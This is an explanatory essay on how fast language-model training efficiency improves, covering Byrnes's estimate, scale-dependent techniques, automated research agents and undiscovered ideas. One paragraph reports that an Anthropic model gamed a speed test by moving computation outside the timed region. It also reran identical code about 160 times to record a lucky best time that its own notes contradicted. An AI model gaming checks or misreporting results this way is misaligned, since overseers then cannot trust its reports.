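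The guess has three main parts. Mixture-of-experts designs account for a factor of 2 to 3. SwiGLU, RMSNorm, rotary encoding, the cosine schedule and better tokenizers together account for less than 1.5, a figure Byrnes takes from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Techniques Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including Muon, account for another 2. The upper values multiply to 9. The factor of 1.5 may be too low, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 for four of these changes. That would raise the product to about 16, or roughly 40% a year.

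Byrnes's best example of a quick fix is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this in 2020, and the Chinchilla study replaced it in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the old rule was wrong partly because it came from small models and used the same warmup length for all of them. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes OpenAI tested and diverge only in larger runs. Byrnes suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge, and that researchers then found it fairly soon. Finding it also took many large, expensive runs.

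Byrnes thinks this record supports a view he loosely attributes to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. On this view, people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that many improvements always remain, which would take thousands of person-years to find and would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes makes an exception for entirely new approaches, which may be hard to discover.

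In 2018 Christiano went further. He thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and all the technology of 2017 except AI research, could nearly match the best results of 2017 within three years. The field's history is not a fair test of this claim. Far more than 20 people took eight years after CUDA's release in 2007 to produce batch normalization and residual connections, but they started with much weaker graphics chips than those of 2017, and most researchers were working on other methods.

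### Objections to Byrnes's estimate

One commenter objected that Byrnes had counted too few techniques. Gundlach and colleagues tested about six, but the commenter estimated that the field had produced more than 40 and listed many from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. After comments like this, Byrnes raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. Gundlach replied that his paper covers only the years up to mid-2023, so it was never meant to include most of the list. A long list also does not necessarily mean a large total gain. The commenter valued Muon alone at a factor of 2, but Wen and colleagues measured a factor of between 1.1 and 1.4 in controlled tests.

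A commenter also objected that training that rewards a model for correct answers in mathematics or programming should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more training compute on some tests. Byrnes agrees that such changes matter but leaves them out of his factor of 10. His argument is therefore about doing the same kind of training more efficiently, and it offers little evidence about how many new kinds of training remain.

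A company's yearly efficiency figures can also stay flat even when its engineers invent a great deal to improve the code. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then adds more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made the run 1.5 times as fast, but the company's efficiency looks unchanged from the year before. Such fixes fit the view that solutions follow soon after problems.

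Byrnes has support from people who think most recent gains came from data. Beren Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. He credits most of the difference to larger training sets that better match the tasks people care about. To check this, he proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data. Patel and Han later ran a similar experiment, and in their small models data contributed more than design. Millidge also saw signs that changes to the network and optimizer were becoming more important again, so the slow years after 2022 may not be typical.

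### How larger training runs can reveal new improvements

There may be few improvements left to find at today's scale but many at scales nobody has reached. Tillman develops this idea in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026.

If each technique saved the same share of compute at every scale, the same techniques would be useful at every scale. Larger training runs would not make them easier to recognise, and a technique that cuts compute by a factor of 3 today would still cut it by a factor of 3 if someone found it two years later. But if a technique's value grows with compute, larger runs make some techniques useful that were not worth having before, and a discovery that comes later is worth more when it comes.

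Larger runs also make a good technique harder to miss. Suppose a technique's gain doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, and a clumsy first version achieves only half of the gain:

| Training compute (operations) | Gain if done well | Gain if done badly |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Someone who tried the clumsy version at 10¹⁸ operations would see training become less efficient and drop the idea, but at 10²² operations the same version would clearly succeed. In Tillman's example, if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible implementation might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers could hardly overlook that.

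Small tests can also make a change look more useful than it is at large scale. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Tillman mentions a study in which the benefit of filtering data shrinks as compute increases, until it is best not to filter at all.

Tillman's figures come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and several have since changed:

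| Compute-equivalent gain | As Tillman cites it | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| Better balance of model size and text | About 10 or more for leading models | 3.7 at 2023 compute |
| Total for leading models | 21,400, from 2017 to 2025 | 3,360, from 2012 to 2023 |

The two totals cover different years, so only part of the drop is a correction. For the years up to 2023, the paper's total fell from 6,930 to 3,360, though the first figure comes from a commenter who quoted an earlier version. But Gundlach and colleagues may undervalue mixture-of-experts designs, which they treat as a constant factor of 2. Tillman cites a factor of 7 at 10²² operations from one study and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ from another. The sizes differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

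By the old figures, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the switch to transformers. The current version suggests that at 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency may have risen only 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

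Tillman thinks that scale dependence could either lower or raise an estimate of future progress at fixed compute. It lowers the estimate if the future resembles the past, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked. But scale dependence is also a reason to doubt that the future will resemble the past. If different techniques work at each scale, the number available at one scale is weak evidence of the number available at the next. Researchers limited to runs of 10³² operations might find many improvements that do not exist for runs of 10²⁷.

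The case for raising the estimate is weaker, because Tillman supports it only with analogies. One is that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can.

The argument also affects proposals to limit AI development. If fewer improvements can erode a cap on the size of training runs, the cap would remain effective for longer than its supporters feared. Restricting research while training runs keep growing would probably work less well, because larger runs would make improvements easier to notice.

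Scale is not the whole explanation, though. Ho points out that models improved considerably over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. He also doubts that many large improvements are available at fixed compute, because researchers would probably have found them already. But researchers neglected the ReLU for a long time, so that argument is not conclusive.

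### What automated search has found

The 31-fold speedup in the nanoGPT speedrun shows that there was a lot left to gain at fixed scale, but by METR's count most of the speedup came from already published ideas. AI agents can now search for training improvements with far more trials than a person could manage.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave agents the code for one speedrun record and measured what share of the next record's improvement they could match. If people had cut the time from 300 seconds to 250 and an agent reached 290, it scored 20%. In some trials the agents also got hints as pseudocode, a short description or a miniature paper. Without hints, any faster program counted, so agents could find improvements of their own.

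None of the four models tested recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average without hints. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 43% with pseudocode at best and 46% with all three kinds of hint. When it had to build on its own earlier programs, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. The models date from early 2025, and agents have since set speedrun records. The agents tested often failed even when the researchers told them what to change, so their low scores mostly reflect weak programming and are poor evidence about how many improvements remain.

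In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent works on code that trains a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent proposes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the loss on new text falls. One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Fortune (2026) reports that in a longer run the agent tried 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped.

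Applied together to a larger model, these 20 changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a factor of 1.12, or about half a percent per change on average. Keeping every change that appears to help will also keep some that only had lucky runs. The result on the larger model shows that the changes helped as a group, but not that each one did.

Most of what the agent found was tuning. Garry's List reproduces part of the record for another run, which kept 15 of 83 changes. The kept changes include a smaller batch, a short warmup, a longer cooldown, smaller starting values for one set of multipliers, new learning rates and slower rotation in the position encoding, all of which adjust existing techniques.

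Others were corrections. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing multiplier in the attention calculation and a set of weights that had no regularization. Karpathy had thought the code was already fairly well tuned, so even experts miss some easy gains, though these were small.

The largest gains come from a task that Anthropic gives each new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's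 report on its tests of the model, gives intermediate speedups of 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic warns that the factor depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it is not a real-world training speedup. Since the goal is speed and the checks stay the same, most of the gain probably comes from faster code for much the same calculation. In the well-optimized nanoGPT code, that kind of change contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The rise from 3 to 52 therefore shows how quickly AI models improved at optimizing code, but not that 52-fold improvements remain to be found in real training runs.

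Automated search also produces false gains. In some trials, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the part of the program that the test timed, and Anthropic excluded those results. In a separate optimization job, the model ran about 160 further experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.47 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes listed a typical time of about 7.58.

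A different Anthropic experiment came closer to invention. Agents looked for ways for a weaker model to train a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. They recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, compared with 23% for two researchers who had worked on the problem for about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

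So far, these searches have produced tuning and faster code more often than new techniques. This is what one would expect if researchers quickly find most of what helps, but the design of the searches also makes it more likely. A five-minute run on a small model cannot reveal a technique that helps only in long runs or large networks, and agents that learned from published research may tend to propose what people have already tried.

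### Ideas that nobody has found or published

This history includes only techniques that someone eventually found, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding any given idea, starting in 1986. After 40 years they would have found about 70% of the ideas, with an average delay of 17 years. The average for all the ideas, including the 30% still missing, would be 33 years. We cannot estimate that missing share from the dates of known techniques.

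Repeated discoveries provide a little more evidence about how many simple improvements remain. Several groups independently arrived at nearly the same curve as the GELU, and an automated search found the squared ReLU after researchers had already studied it. If two independent searches each find 10 techniques and 5 are the same, the pool probably contains about 20. Frequent overlap would suggest that few very simple changes remain. But researchers share textbooks, code and habits, so their searches are not independent, and they may all be overlooking the same ideas.

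The sample is also small. The eight techniques from 2010 to 2017 spread as the same chips and large data sets became available, so they resemble one event more than eight. Byrnes does not regard the history of language models as strong evidence either, and notes that image classification might give a different picture. The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured there over seven years works out to an efficiency gain of about 72% a year, more than twice Byrnes's figure for language models. Far more people now work on neural networks than in the 1990s, and they share code and can test an idea within hours, so the old delays may not be a good guide to future ones.

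Laboratories also keep some of their methods secret. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading companies often find improvements that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. He guessed that efficiency was then rising about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that such figures count some hardware gains twice, but outsiders cannot check this.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between companies. One commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. When Byrnes asked why, the commenter mostly declined to explain, saying only that the developers of the newer models had made no simple mistake but were behind DeepMind. Byrnes thought data could account for the gap, because Gopher's training collection contained about 20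 times as much text from books. If unpublished techniques account for part of the gap, his factor of 10 is too low for the leading companies, and everyone else has yet to find those techniques.
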